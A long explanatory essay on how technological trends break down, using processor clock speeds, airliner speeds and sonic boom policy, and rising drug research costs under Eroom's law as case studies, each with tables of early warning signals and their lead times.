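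Designers responded by relying more on the clock. An editorial by MicroDesign Resources (1998), publisher of a newsletter on processors, reported that designers had become unwilling to give up any clock speed for more complex designs, partly for marketing ("frequency sells") but mainly because a faster clock was more likely to bring real gains in performance. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* reports that work per cycle had grown about tenfold per decade and then levelled off, after which makers raised clock speeds at up to a hundredfold per decade to keep performance on its old path. Anyone who followed only clock speed would have seen growth accelerate.

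Memory was the other lagging component. Gelsinger reported that the time to fetch data from main memory had stayed almost constant while clock speed rose 50-fold. If a fetch takes 100 nanoseconds, a processor at 20 megahertz waits 2 cycles, one at 1 gigahertz waits 100, and one at 10 gigahertz would wait 1,000. Caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, avoid many of these waits. But as clock speed rises, the processor spends a larger share of the added cycles waiting.

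### The talk of February 2001

Gelsinger presented these figures on 5 February 2001, in a plenary talk at the main conference for chip designers. He extended the trends of the past thirty years to 2008, with transistor counts and clock speed both doubling every two years, chips growing 14% in area and voltage falling only slightly. The projected power was far too high for practical use, and he concluded that "business as usual" would not work.

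He was blunter outside the paper, telling journalists that by 2010 chips would give off more heat per unit of area than a nuclear reactor (IT World Canada, *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*). At the talk he said nobody knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip, and acknowledged that Intel had given up efficiency for frequency by building deeper pipelines (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*).

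Yet the paper ends with a prediction that the microprocessor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Clock speeds at the time were about 1 gigahertz, so they would have had to double roughly every two years for nine years. Gelsinger had just described the power consumption that would result from this same growth rate as prohibitive.

One reason may be Intel's experience with an earlier forecast. In 1989 Gelsinger and his colleagues predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at more than 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4 of 2000 nearly matched the transistor count but ran at 1,500 megahertz. Gelsinger took this as evidence that Intel had underestimated how much frequency could grow, and he presented the 2010 forecast as equally bold. He also listed remedies for the power problem, including special-purpose circuits, larger caches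 and several processors on one chip. These remedies would let a chip do more work without a faster clock, so they were better reasons to expect continued growth in performance than in clock speed.

The forecast was right about transistor count but wrong about clock speed. Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010, the Core i7-980X, had about 1.17 billion transistors and a base clock speed of 3.33 gigahertz.

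Other forecasts from the period were similar:

| Made in | Forecast by | Target year | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Industry roadmap | 2005 | 4.15 GHz |
| 1999 | Carnegie Mellon lecture | 2009 | 10 GHz |
| 2000 | Intel, list of facts for the press | 2005 | 10 GHz |
| February 2001 | Gelsinger | 2010 | 20–30 GHz |
| September 2001 | Intel, developer conference | 2007 | Over 10 GHz |
| October 2001 | Bill Pohlman, formerly of Intel | 2005 | 10 GHz |
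| 2001 | Industry roadmap | 2005 | 5.2 GHz |
| 2001 | Industry roadmap | 2010 | 11.5 GHz |

AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* printed the 2000 list, which paired 10 gigahertz with a supply voltage below 1 volt. The September 2001 forecast survives in an Intel slide that Pohlman (2001) used in *Overcoming the Barriers to 10Ghz Processors*. Pohlman had led the design of Intel's early 8086 processor and by then ran a company that sold power-supply technology for fast chips. He called heat the major "show-stopper", but estimated when processors would reach 10 gigahertz by assuming that their speed would keep doubling about every eighteen months.

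Intel's fastest processor in 2005 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. The closest forecast was 4.15 gigahertz, from the 1999 roadmap. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that figure while the industry was revising the roadmap. The revision raised the 2005 forecast to 5.2 gigahertz and projected 28.8 for 2016, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group. Another slide in the set is headed "Speed knob running out".

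Part of this inconsistency comes from the roadmap's role as a set of targets for suppliers. But the people who wrote it were also slow to account for the power limit in their frequency forecasts. A review of successive editions, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, found that the forecasts stayed far too high through 2005. In 2007 the roadmap finally added maximum power to its reasons for slower clocks and cut the long-range growth rate to about 8% a year. When the reviewer asked Robert Dennard whether the earlier numbers had been wishful, he declined to judge but replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

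Optimism was also reasonable because clock speed growth had recovered before. It had flattened in the mid-1980s and then picked up again after the industry moved to CMOS circuits, so that pause was a false alarm. But in 2001, no replacement for CMOS was ready. The review of the roadmaps notes that a standard textbook had pointed this out in its 1995 edition.

### The break in 2004

Clock speed rose quickly until shortly before the break. Intel's Pentium 4 went from 1.5 gigahertz in late 2000 to 3.06 in November 2002, slightly more than doubling in two years. Two and a half years later it had reached only 3.8 gigahertz, according to AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power*. That was growth of about 9% a year; at the earlier pace, it would have passed 7 gigahertz.

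In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, the matching server chip. It moved their engineers to dual-core processors, which have two complete processing units on one piece of silicon, and brought those designs forward by 12 to 18 months.

Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that the decision to cancel the chips had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing problems in preparing them for volume production. He said dual-core products could arrive early enough to make more business sense. But reports at the time said both cancelled chips would use even more power than Prescott, the already hot Pentium 4 that Tejas was due to replace. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to continuing trouble making high-frequency chips in the 90-nanometre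 process. According to the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall".

The evidence favours power as the main cause. Sun Microsystems had dropped one of its own processors in favour of a multi-core design a month earlier, so the pressure was not unique to Intel. Kircos's denial may still have been accurate in a narrow sense, because a company may be able to make a chip that runs too hot to be worth selling.

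Intel next postponed the 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 from late 2004 to 2005, citing inventory, market and internal problems, and then cancelled it in October 2004, as CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* reported. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* still predicted that Intel would pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but the Pentium 4 line never did. The break dates to 2004 by Intel's plans, or to late 2002 by the speeds of the chips it sold. The lead times below use 2004 as the date of the break.

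| Year | Signal | Kind | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Designers struggle to raise work per cycle | Lagging component | 6 years |
| 1999 | Pollack's rule | Lagging component | 5 years |
| 2000 | Cycle length nears its minimum in gate delays | One-off gain | 4 years |
| 2001 | Projected power passes any practical limit | Known limit | 3 years |
| 2003 | Clock speed falls behind a two-year doubling | Departure from forecast | 1 year |
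| 2004 | Intel postpones the 4 GHz Pentium 4 | Missed schedule | Under 1 year |

Signals that took technical knowledge to recognize appeared years before those visible in product announcements. Among the technical signals, the number of gate delays per clock cycle was the most specific to clock speed. Pollack's rule and slow memory showed that faster clocks were becoming less useful, but designers could still have built them.

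### Several cores, and what continued

Lowering voltage and frequency together reduces power steeply, which is why two slower cores can outperform one fast core on the same power budget. Naffziger's *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, a 2006 presentation for the chipmaker AMD, gives the example of two cores running at 85% of the original voltage and frequency, which together would do about 1.7 times the work for the same power. By the formula above, those cores would use 2 × 0.85³, or about 1.2 times the original power. Power would be equal at about 79% of the original voltage and frequency, where the two cores would do about 1.6 times the work.

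The gain from a second core depends on being able to lower the voltage. If a chip is already at its minimum voltage, each of the two cores must run at half speed to stay within the same power limit, so there is no gain. It also depends on software that can divide its work among cores. If 10% of a program's work has to run in sequence, eight cores make it only 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8), or about 4.7, times as fast.

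Designers also moved away from very deep pipelines. Prescott had 31 stages, while Intel's Core 2 of 2006 had 14, and Naffziger's chart of pipeline lengths shows the shorter design as about twice as power-efficient.

The speed of a single sequence of instructions improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), and gains were much smaller afterwards. Chip power levelled off at about the same time. Chipmakers kept adding transistors after 2004 and used many of them for cores and caches.

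In 2026 processors still run at single-digit gigahertz. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip from 2024, can reach 6.2 gigahertz for short periods on its fastest cores. This speed is about 1.6 times the top speed of the Pentium 4 twenty years earlier, a gain of roughly 2.5% a year.

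## Aircraft speed: faster flight that too few would pay for

Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz chip before anyone could buy one, but aircraft makers did bring a faster product to market. Concorde, a British and French airliner, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only the two countries' national airlines ever bought it, and other airliners still fly no faster than those of 1960. Supersonic flight was possible but expensive, so the question before the speed trend broke was who would pay for it.

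### Two series, two breaks

Engineers often give an aircraft's speed as a Mach number, which is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels at about 1,225 km/h at sea level and about 1,060 km/h in the colder air where airliners cruise.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (km/h) | Type of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | About 50 | First powered flight |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 204 | Official record |
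| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 755 | Official record, propeller |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 | 1,078 | First crewed flight past Mach 1, rocket |
| 1959 | Convair F-106 | 2,456 | Official record, jet |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 | Official record, jet |
| 1967 | North American X-15 | 7,274 | Fastest crewed aircraft, rocket |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 3,530 | Official record, jet |

The official airspeed record rose by about 5% a year from 1913 to 1939 and by about 6% a year from 1945 to 1965, but it has risen by only 6% in total since then. An earlier slowdown did not mark the end of the trend. Growth fell to about 3% a year between 1945 and 1955, while designers struggled with the speed of sound, and then the record rose by 86% in just over four years. Rocket planes are counted separately because they carried their own oxygen and a bomber had to lift them into the air.

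Airliners reached their plateau earlier:

| In service from | Airliner | Cruising speed (km/h) | Mach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | About 330 | 0.3 |
| 1953 | Douglas DC-7 | About 580 | 0.5 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | About 900 | 0.8–0.85 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | About 900 | 0.85 |
| 1976 | Concorde | About 2,150 | 2.0 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | About 900 | 0.85 |

Military aircraft set the speed record, and their buyers did not depend on ticket sales. Those buyers' demand for speed weakened when missiles took over some of the aircraft's work. In the late 1950s the US Air Force was developing the B-70, a bomber meant to cruise at Mach 3. In 1959 President Eisenhower cancelled all but one prototype because of the projected cost and the progress of missiles, according to NASA's *Quieting the Boom*, a history of sonic boom research. The speed record leveled off six years later. Airlines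 stopped pursuing higher speeds for a different reason, which begins with drag.

### Drag near the speed of sound

An aircraft flying well below the speed of sound sends pressure pulses ahead of it. As it speeds up, the pulses have less time to move ahead of it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains that at Mach 1 they merge into a shock wave, an almost instantaneous jump in pressure. The engines must supply the energy that goes into making shock waves, and engineers call the resulting resistance wave drag.

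Wave drag starts before the aircraft reaches Mach 1. Air speeds up as it flows over the curved top of a wing, so it can pass the speed of sound there while the aircraft is at Mach 0.7 or 0.8. Drag then climbs steeply as the aircraft gains another Mach 0.1 or 0.2.

Designers found two ways to delay or reduce the rise in drag near Mach 1. In 1935 the German engineer Adolf Busemann proposed sweeping the wings back, since a swept wing responds mainly to the part of the airflow perpendicular to its front edge. At Mach 0.85, a wing swept back 35 degrees behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.7. In 1951 Richard Whitcomb, an American government engineer, discovered the area rule, which relates shock waves near Mach 1 to how the aircraft's total cross-section changes along its length. Narrowing the fuselage where the wings join it therefore reduces drag.

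Swept wings let airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the speed at which drag rises steeply. The area rule helped fighters pass Mach 1. Neither method removes wave drag from an aircraft that stays above Mach 1 for hours.

### Propellers: a known limit that led to a replacement

Engineers had already met this problem in propellers. The tip of a propeller spins as it moves forward with the aircraft, so it reaches the speed of sound well before the aircraft does. Its drag then rises and its thrust falls. Time reported that the new B-29 bomber's 16-foot propellers turned at only a third of the engines' speed to avoid "supersonic" effects at the tips.

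A rough calculation shows why the propeller was geared to turn more slowly than the engine. If a 16-foot propeller turned 2,700 times a minute with the engine, its tips would move at about 690 metres a second, more than twice the speed of sound. At a third of that rate, they move at 230 metres a second. Adding a forward speed of 160 metres a second (about 580 km/h) gives √(230² + 160²), or 280 metres a second, just under the speed of sound at altitude. At a forward speed of 250 metres a second (900 km/h), the tips reach 340 metres a second and are supersonic again. Slower gearing helps only up to a point, because the forward speed alone is already most of the speed of sound.

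The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), used this case to define a "presumptive anomaly". Engineers face one when the current method still works, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different method would do much better. In the late 1920s propeller aircraft were still breaking records, but aerodynamic theory suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound and that a propeller could not drive it efficiently at that speed.

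Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently developed jet engines. Whittle applied for his patent in January 1930, nine years before a propeller aircraft last set the outright speed record. The first jet aircraft flew in August 1939. Propeller speeds then stalled, and the piston-engined record for level flight is now 855 km/h, only 13% above the 1939 figure. The outright record kept rising because jets took over.

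Engineers had correctly identified a limit before progress broke down in one method, but the overall trend continued. The same kind of signal preceded the end of voltage scaling in chips, where engineers had no affordable replacement for the transistor. For aircraft, a replacement existed in theory by 1930, and air forces preparing for war were willing to pay for it. When airliners approached Mach 1, jet engines could already push an aircraft past it, so the remaining problem was cost.

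### Fuel per seat

The Breguet range equation, a standard formula for cruising flight, links distance to fuel:

R = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

R is the distance, V the speed, and c the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, the number of tonnes of aircraft that one tonne of thrust can hold up in steady flight. W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, which differ by the weight of the fuel burned.

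The table uses round figures for a large subsonic jet of the 1970s and for an aircraft like Concorde, over 6,000 km.

| | Subsonic jet | Concorde-like |
|---|---|---|
| Speed V (km/h) | 900 | 2,150 |
| Fuel use c (per hour) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| V / c (km) | 1,500 | 1,790 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 17 | 7 |
| Starting weight ÷ final weight | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| Fuel per tonne of final weight | 0.27 t | 0.61 t |
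| Final weight per seat | 0.6 t | 1.0 t |
| Fuel per seat | 0.16 t | 0.61 t |

The supersonic aircraft needs nearly four times as much fuel per seat, mostly because its lift-to-drag ratio is 7 instead of 17. With a ratio of 17, it would need about 0.22 tonnes of fuel per tonne of final weight instead of 0.61. This 2.8-fold difference is larger than 17 divided by 7 because an aircraft that burns more fuel must also carry the extra fuel. The engines burn twice as much per hour for the same thrust, but the aircraft covers 2.4 times the distance in that hour, so V/c is slightly better. The formula leaves out take-off and climb, when Concorde burned fuel fastest.

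Heavy fuel loads also leave little room for mistakes about weight. Concorde weighed about 79 tonnes empty, and 100 passengers with luggage weigh about 10. If the empty weight of a design like that came out 5% too high, it could carry about 40% fewer passengers.

A faster aircraft can save money by making more trips a day with the same crew and purchase price. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing won the American competition to build a supersonic airliner in December 1966 with a claim that the aircraft would cost less per seat-mile than the 707. The claim was plausible only if fuel stayed cheap and the aircraft flew full on many routes.

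### Heat at higher speeds

Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop against its nose heats up. For air at temperature T, in degrees above absolute zero, the result is about T × (1 + 0.2M²), where M is the Mach number. In cruising air at −56 °C this gives:

| Mach | Temperature at the nose |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | −25 °C |
| 2.0 | 117 °C |
| 2.7 | 259 °C |
| 3.2 | 387 °C |

Aluminium weakens during long periods at temperatures much higher than Concorde's. At a NASA conference in September 1963, engineers discussed steel or titanium skins for cruising at Mach 2.7 or more. NASA says such an aircraft would cost much more to make than an aluminium one built for Mach 2.2.

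The extra speed beyond Mach 2 was also worth less to passengers. Cruising 5,500 km takes about 6.1 hours at Mach 0.85, 2.6 hours at Mach 2 and 1.9 hours at Mach 2.7. Going from Mach 0.85 to Mach 2 saves three and a half hours, while going from Mach 2 to Mach 2.7, which required a new material, saves about 40 minutes.

### Trying out sonic booms on the public

A supersonic aircraft's shock waves spread out behind it in a cone. People hear a sonic boom when the cone sweeps over them, all along the aircraft's path and not only when it passes Mach 1. Researchers measure a boom as extra pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). A boom of 2 psf is sudden but tiny compared with normal air pressure, which is about 2,116 psf.

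Early forecasts underestimated the sonic boom. In November 1954 a US Air Force laboratory predicted that supersonic flight above 35,000 feet might produce no boom. In 1961 a B-58 bomber climbed to 75,000 feet, and its boom was stronger than researchers had predicted.

From July 1961 to January 1962, the Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over St. Louis 87 times. About 35% of the more than 1,000 residents interviewed were annoyed. The Air Force received about 3,000 complaints during the test and eventually approved 825 damage claims.

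The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) then ran a larger trial in Oklahoma City. From February to July 1964, military aircraft made eight booms a day, 1,253 in all, along a fixed track. Interviewers spoke to almost 3,000 adults three times and presented the survey as a general one about life in the area. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported the results:

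| Period | Average boom near the track | More than a little annoyed | Could live with eight a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 psf | 37% | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

Borsky wrote that the "overwhelming majority" felt they could learn to live with the booms, but his own table showed annoyance growing over the trial. He attributed this mainly to stronger booms and possibly also to longer exposure. Because the FAA had raised the intensity as the weeks passed, the trial could not separate the two effects.

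Conditions in the city also favoured acceptance of the booms. Almost a third of residents had personal or family ties to aviation, and the FAA made no booms at night. Among people who thought that the supersonic airliner was essential, that local booms were unavoidable and that booms did no damage, 92% could accept them at the end of the tests, against 57% of those with the opposite views. More than 40% of residents thought the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage to the test houses.

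Time's *Aviation Boom Town*, written during the trial, still predicted that supersonic airliners would be crisscrossing the country in the early 1970s. Even a 27% refusal rate was a serious problem because each flight's boom would reach so much land. By NASA's rule of thumb, a boom is heard across a strip about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. An airliner at 60,000 feet on a 2,500-mile route would expose about 150,000 square miles to its boom, roughly a twentieth of the contiguous United States. The FAA had planned another long trial over a different city, with night flights, but dropped it after the public reaction.

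Researchers looked for aircraft shapes that would make the boom quieter. At a NASA conference in 1967, Wallace Hayes of Princeton called the boom below the aircraft "truly inescapable" and said designers could only hope to minimise it. A year later, Antonio Ferri of New York University suggested that a 300-foot airliner might produce a boom of about 1 psf, half of what existing designs would produce. In Oklahoma City, 37% of people were annoyed by booms close to that level.

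### The Boeing 2707

The American programme began partly in response to Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build in November 1962. The FAA asked manufacturers for proposals in August 1963, a month before the NASA conference where engineers raised serious doubts about cost and feasibility. Manufacturers had made clear that they needed direct federal money. AirlineRatings puts the price of two prototypes at $1.44 billion in 1967 dollars.

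Twenty-six airlines took 122 delivery positions for the Boeing 2707, an average of fewer than five each. A delivery position reserved a place in the queue without committing the airline to buy at the final price. An airline that stood to lose a lot by being last had reason to reserve a place even if it doubted the aircraft. The orders were therefore weak evidence of demand, and the manufacturers' insistence on public money was better evidence that private investors doubted there was enough demand.

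The engineering also went badly. Boeing's wings, designed to swing back in flight, proved too heavy, so in 1968 the company replaced them with a fixed triangular wing. Whitcomb, who had discovered the area rule, left the work because he judged the aircraft would never be commercially practical.

On 3 December 1970 the Senate rejected further funding, according to HistoryLink. Congress kept the programme going for a few months while it debated, and in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end it. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars, and Boeing needed at least another $500 million to fly two prototypes, according to Gizmodo.

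The lead times below are measured to 1971, when the American plan for faster airliners ended. Airliner speeds had stopped rising around 1960, but they had always risen in steps, so a flat decade was not alarming. Public annoyance counts as a sign of weakening demand because a government that expects complaints closes routes, and airlines lose the customers on those routes.

| Year | Signal | Kind | Lead time |
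|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | St. Louis trial: about 35% annoyed | Weakening demand | 9 years |
| 1963 | Speeds above about Mach 2.2 need costlier materials | Rising effort | 8 years |
| 1964 | Oklahoma City trial: 27% would not accept the booms | Weakening demand | 7 years |
| 1967 | Hayes: designers cannot remove the boom | Known limit | 4 years |
| 1968 | Boeing abandons its swing-wing design | Missed schedule | 3 years |
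| 1970 | Senate rejects funding | Weakening demand | Under 1 year |

### Physics, economics or regulation

Concorde flew for 27 years, so physics did not rule out supersonic airliners. Physics explains why each seat was expensive and why airliner speeds levelled off at Mach 0.85, but the decision not to pay for faster flight was economic and political.

The timing counts against regulation as the main explanation, since the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, two years after Congress had dropped the 2707. But the expectation of a ban mattered earlier. In July 1968 President Johnson signed a law requiring the FAA to control aircraft noise and sonic booms, and many people assumed that it would end supersonic flight over land. Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* argues that booms were the key to the opponents' victory in Congress. It traces the campaign from Bo Lundberg,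 who led it almost alone in the early 1960s, through the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff's Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom to a national coalition in 1970 and 1971.

But the ban did not cover the oceans. Concorde could fly supersonic across the Atlantic, its best market, yet only 14 aircraft entered airline service. Defenders of the regulatory explanation can fairly reply that access to land routes would have spread the development cost over many more aircraft, but it would not have reduced the fuel each flight burned.

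The rise in fuel prices also came too late to explain the first decisions. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, and oil roughly quadrupled in price between October 1973 and early 1974. That increase then made a recovery much less likely. On the figures above, a supersonic seat needs about 150 more gallons of fuel than a subsonic one over 6,000 km. The extra fuel costs $18 at 12 cents a gallon, about what airlines paid in the early 1970s, and $54 at three times that price.

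A later case separates the effects of economics and regulation more clearly. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly at Mach 0.95 or slightly faster, make no sonic boom and need no change in the law. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it at the end of 2002 and used its technology in the slower 787. Weak demand for faster flight at its higher price is therefore the best single explanation for the plateau in airliner speeds. Wave drag made faster flight expensive, and sonic booms shrank the potential market.

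### The position in 2026

In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American company that plans to build a supersonic airliner, flew its small test aircraft, the XB-1, past Mach 1. On 10 February the XB-1 flew supersonic again, using a technique called Mach cutoff, and no boom reached the ground. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft is slow enough, they turn back up before reaching the surface.

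To keep its sonic boom from reaching the ground in still air, the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 1,225 km/h. That is Mach 1.15 at cruising altitude, where the speed of sound is about 1,060 km/h. On a 4,000 km flight, this would cut the cruise from about 4.4 hours to 3.3. NASA had already measured the effect in 1970, using fighters at about Mach 1.1 and microphones on a 1,527-foot tower in Nevada.

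In June 2025 an executive order told the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace it with a limit on boom pressure of 0.11 psf at the ground, about a tenth of the average boom in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City trial. The agency explains that its 1973 rule aimed to protect people from booms, not to forbid speed itself, at a time when researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable. Public comments were due by 17 August 2026, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill that month, according to the full title of Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

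The FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify an airliner based on this rule alone, because it has yet to set limits for take-off and landing noise. It planned to propose those limits later in 2026 (FAA, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). Meanwhile, NASA was testing the X-59, whose shape turns the boom into a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, 2026). The proposed rule would still bar routine flights by such aircraft if their booms exceeded 0.11 psf.

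Repeal would test the regulatory explanation, but under unfavorable conditions. Wave drag is near its worst at Mach 1.15, so an airline would burn a lot of extra fuel to save each passenger about an hour. Firm orders with nonrefundable deposits would be better evidence of demand than the 122 places in Boeing's queue.

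## Drug discovery: rising spending per new medicine

After inflation, drug companies spent about a hundred times as much on each new medicine in 2010 as in 1950. The trend was a steady decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research, so its end around 2010 was an improvement.

Researchers usually test thousands of chemical compounds in the laboratory and try the most promising in animals. A company then runs clinical trials in people, normally in three phases of increasing size, and applies for approval to a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA). Only about 10% of the candidates that enter the first phase win approval, and failures account for about three quarters of the cost of a new drug, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

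### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, which divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the industry's research spending that year. The number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

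At one halving every nine years, sixty years contain about 6.7 halvings, which multiply to a factor of about 100. Some summaries of the paper use a factor of 80, which corresponds to a halving time of 9.5 years. The table shows values calculated from the nine-year trend, working backward from the 2010 average of $2.17 billion per drug given in Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

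| Year | New drugs per billion dollars | Cost per new drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 47 | $21 million |
| 1970 | 10 | $100 million |
| 1990 | 2.2 | $460 million |
| 2010 | 0.46 | $2.17 billion |

Soft Machines, a blog, also extended the trend forwards and found that by 2329 a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output. Its author called this extrapolation ludicrous. It shows that the trend had to end at some point, but a limit three centuries away doesn't help predict when.

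The ratio divides each year's approvals by that year's spending, but a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so most of the money behind a 2010 approval was spent long before 2010. This mismatch has little effect on the trend as long as spending grows steadily. If spending doubles every nine years, it was lower by a factor of 2.2 ten years earlier. Dividing approvals by that earlier spending raises every point on the chart by a factor of 2.2 and leaves the slope unchanged.

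The lag does matter when spending growth changes. If spending had stopped growing in 2000 while approvals stayed flat, the simple ratio would have levelled off at once, but the ratio with a ten-year lag would have kept falling until 2010. The date of any break in this series is therefore uncertain by several years.

### A decline behind a flat line

The number of new drugs approved each year showed little sign of a problem. It stayed at around 20 to 30 until about 2010, according to Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. But spending rose, and *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) charts the increase both for the big American companies and worldwide. At 25 approvals a year, the figures in the table imply that annual spending grew from about $0.5 billion in 1950 to $54 billion in 2010.

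Investors had no strong reason to look more closely at the rising spending per new drug, because profits grew almost as fast as research budgets. Returns on drug research stayed high from at least the 1960s until about 2000. The data were also poor. FDA approval required much less evidence in the 1960s than it does today, and a few drugs bring in most of the money, so averages can mislead.

Still, some people noticed that drug innovation was slowing. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the flow of new drugs to less than half of what the earlier pattern predicted. *Nature* ran an article in 1980 on the causes of the slowdown, and another in 1982 on a possible end to the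 search for new drugs.

Economists had also begun to estimate the cost of a new drug, including the cost of failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. In year-2000 dollars, Ronald Hansen's 1979 estimate was $138 million. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated $318 million in 1991 and $802 million in 2003. Based on publication dates, the cost was doubling about every ten years between the first two estimates and about every nine years between the last two. A reader in 1991 could have calculated nearly the same rate that became famous in 2012, but from only two estimates.

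Clinical trials were growing too. The average application to the FDA covered roughly 1,500 patients in the late 1970s and more than 4,000 by the mid-1990s.

The decline had no break before 2010, so the lead times below are measured to 2000, when returns on drug research began to fall.

| Year | Signal | Kind | Lead time to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | New drugs far below the pre-1962 pattern | Departure from forecast | 27 years |
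| 1991 | Cost per drug has more than doubled since the 1979 estimate | Rising effort | 9 years |
| 1994 | Cheap generic copies fill a third of US prescriptions | Weakening demand | 6 years |
| Mid-1990s | Trials more than twice as large as in the late 1970s | Rising effort | About 5 years |

These warnings were correct about the direction but gave no date. By 1997 new drugs were rapidly changing the outlook for people with AIDS, and some writers celebrated a return to the golden age of the 1940s to 1960s. But the ratio kept falling for more than another decade.

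### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that they are still broadly correct for 1950 to 2010, though he would now describe some of them differently.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) called one cause of rising spending per new drug the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new song would struggle if it had to be better than the Beatles and their whole catalogue were nearly free. New drugs face similar competition from older drugs whose patents have expired, because generic versions often settle at around a tenth of the branded price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90%. Drug companies launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new drug in either field has to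 compete with them.

Effective older drugs also make trials of new ones larger. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed per group is 16 × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the average share of patients who suffer the event the drug should prevent and d is the difference in that share between the groups. If 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack and a drug cuts this to 7%, a trial needs about 1,400 patients per group. If the next drug must beat the first and cuts the rate from 7% to 6%, its trial needs about 9,700 per group.

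This explanation differs from the idea that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit, because old drugs make undiscovered ones less valuable but not harder to discover. Scannell and his co-authors disliked the fruit metaphor partly because it can become circular, with people inferring from poor research results that the remaining drugs are hard to find.

The second cause is the "cautious regulator", meaning that rules tighten after each drug scandal and rarely loosen. The 1962 law is good evidence of this, but one law would cause a single drop, and the decline was already under way in the 1950s and continued at a similar pace for decades after the law. Steady tightening could explain that pattern but is harder to demonstrate. Scannell would now rename this cause, since the regulator probably reflects what society wants. Doctors in the 1950s treated patients as what he calls "experimental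 material", which may have been productive, but few people would want to return to that practice.

Companies also tended to respond to problems by spending more. Returns were good and a large budget signalled status, so managers added people and projects. This explains why spending rose, but not why the higher spending did not lead to more drugs.

The remaining cause is a bias towards brute force, meaning too much faith that faster laboratory methods would produce better medicines. Chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, DNA sequencing sped up more than a billionfold from the 1970s, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet clinical success rates did not improve. Lubroth's summary reports that they stayed flat for fifty years, while Scannell's later work reports that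 candidates fail more often than in the 1970s.

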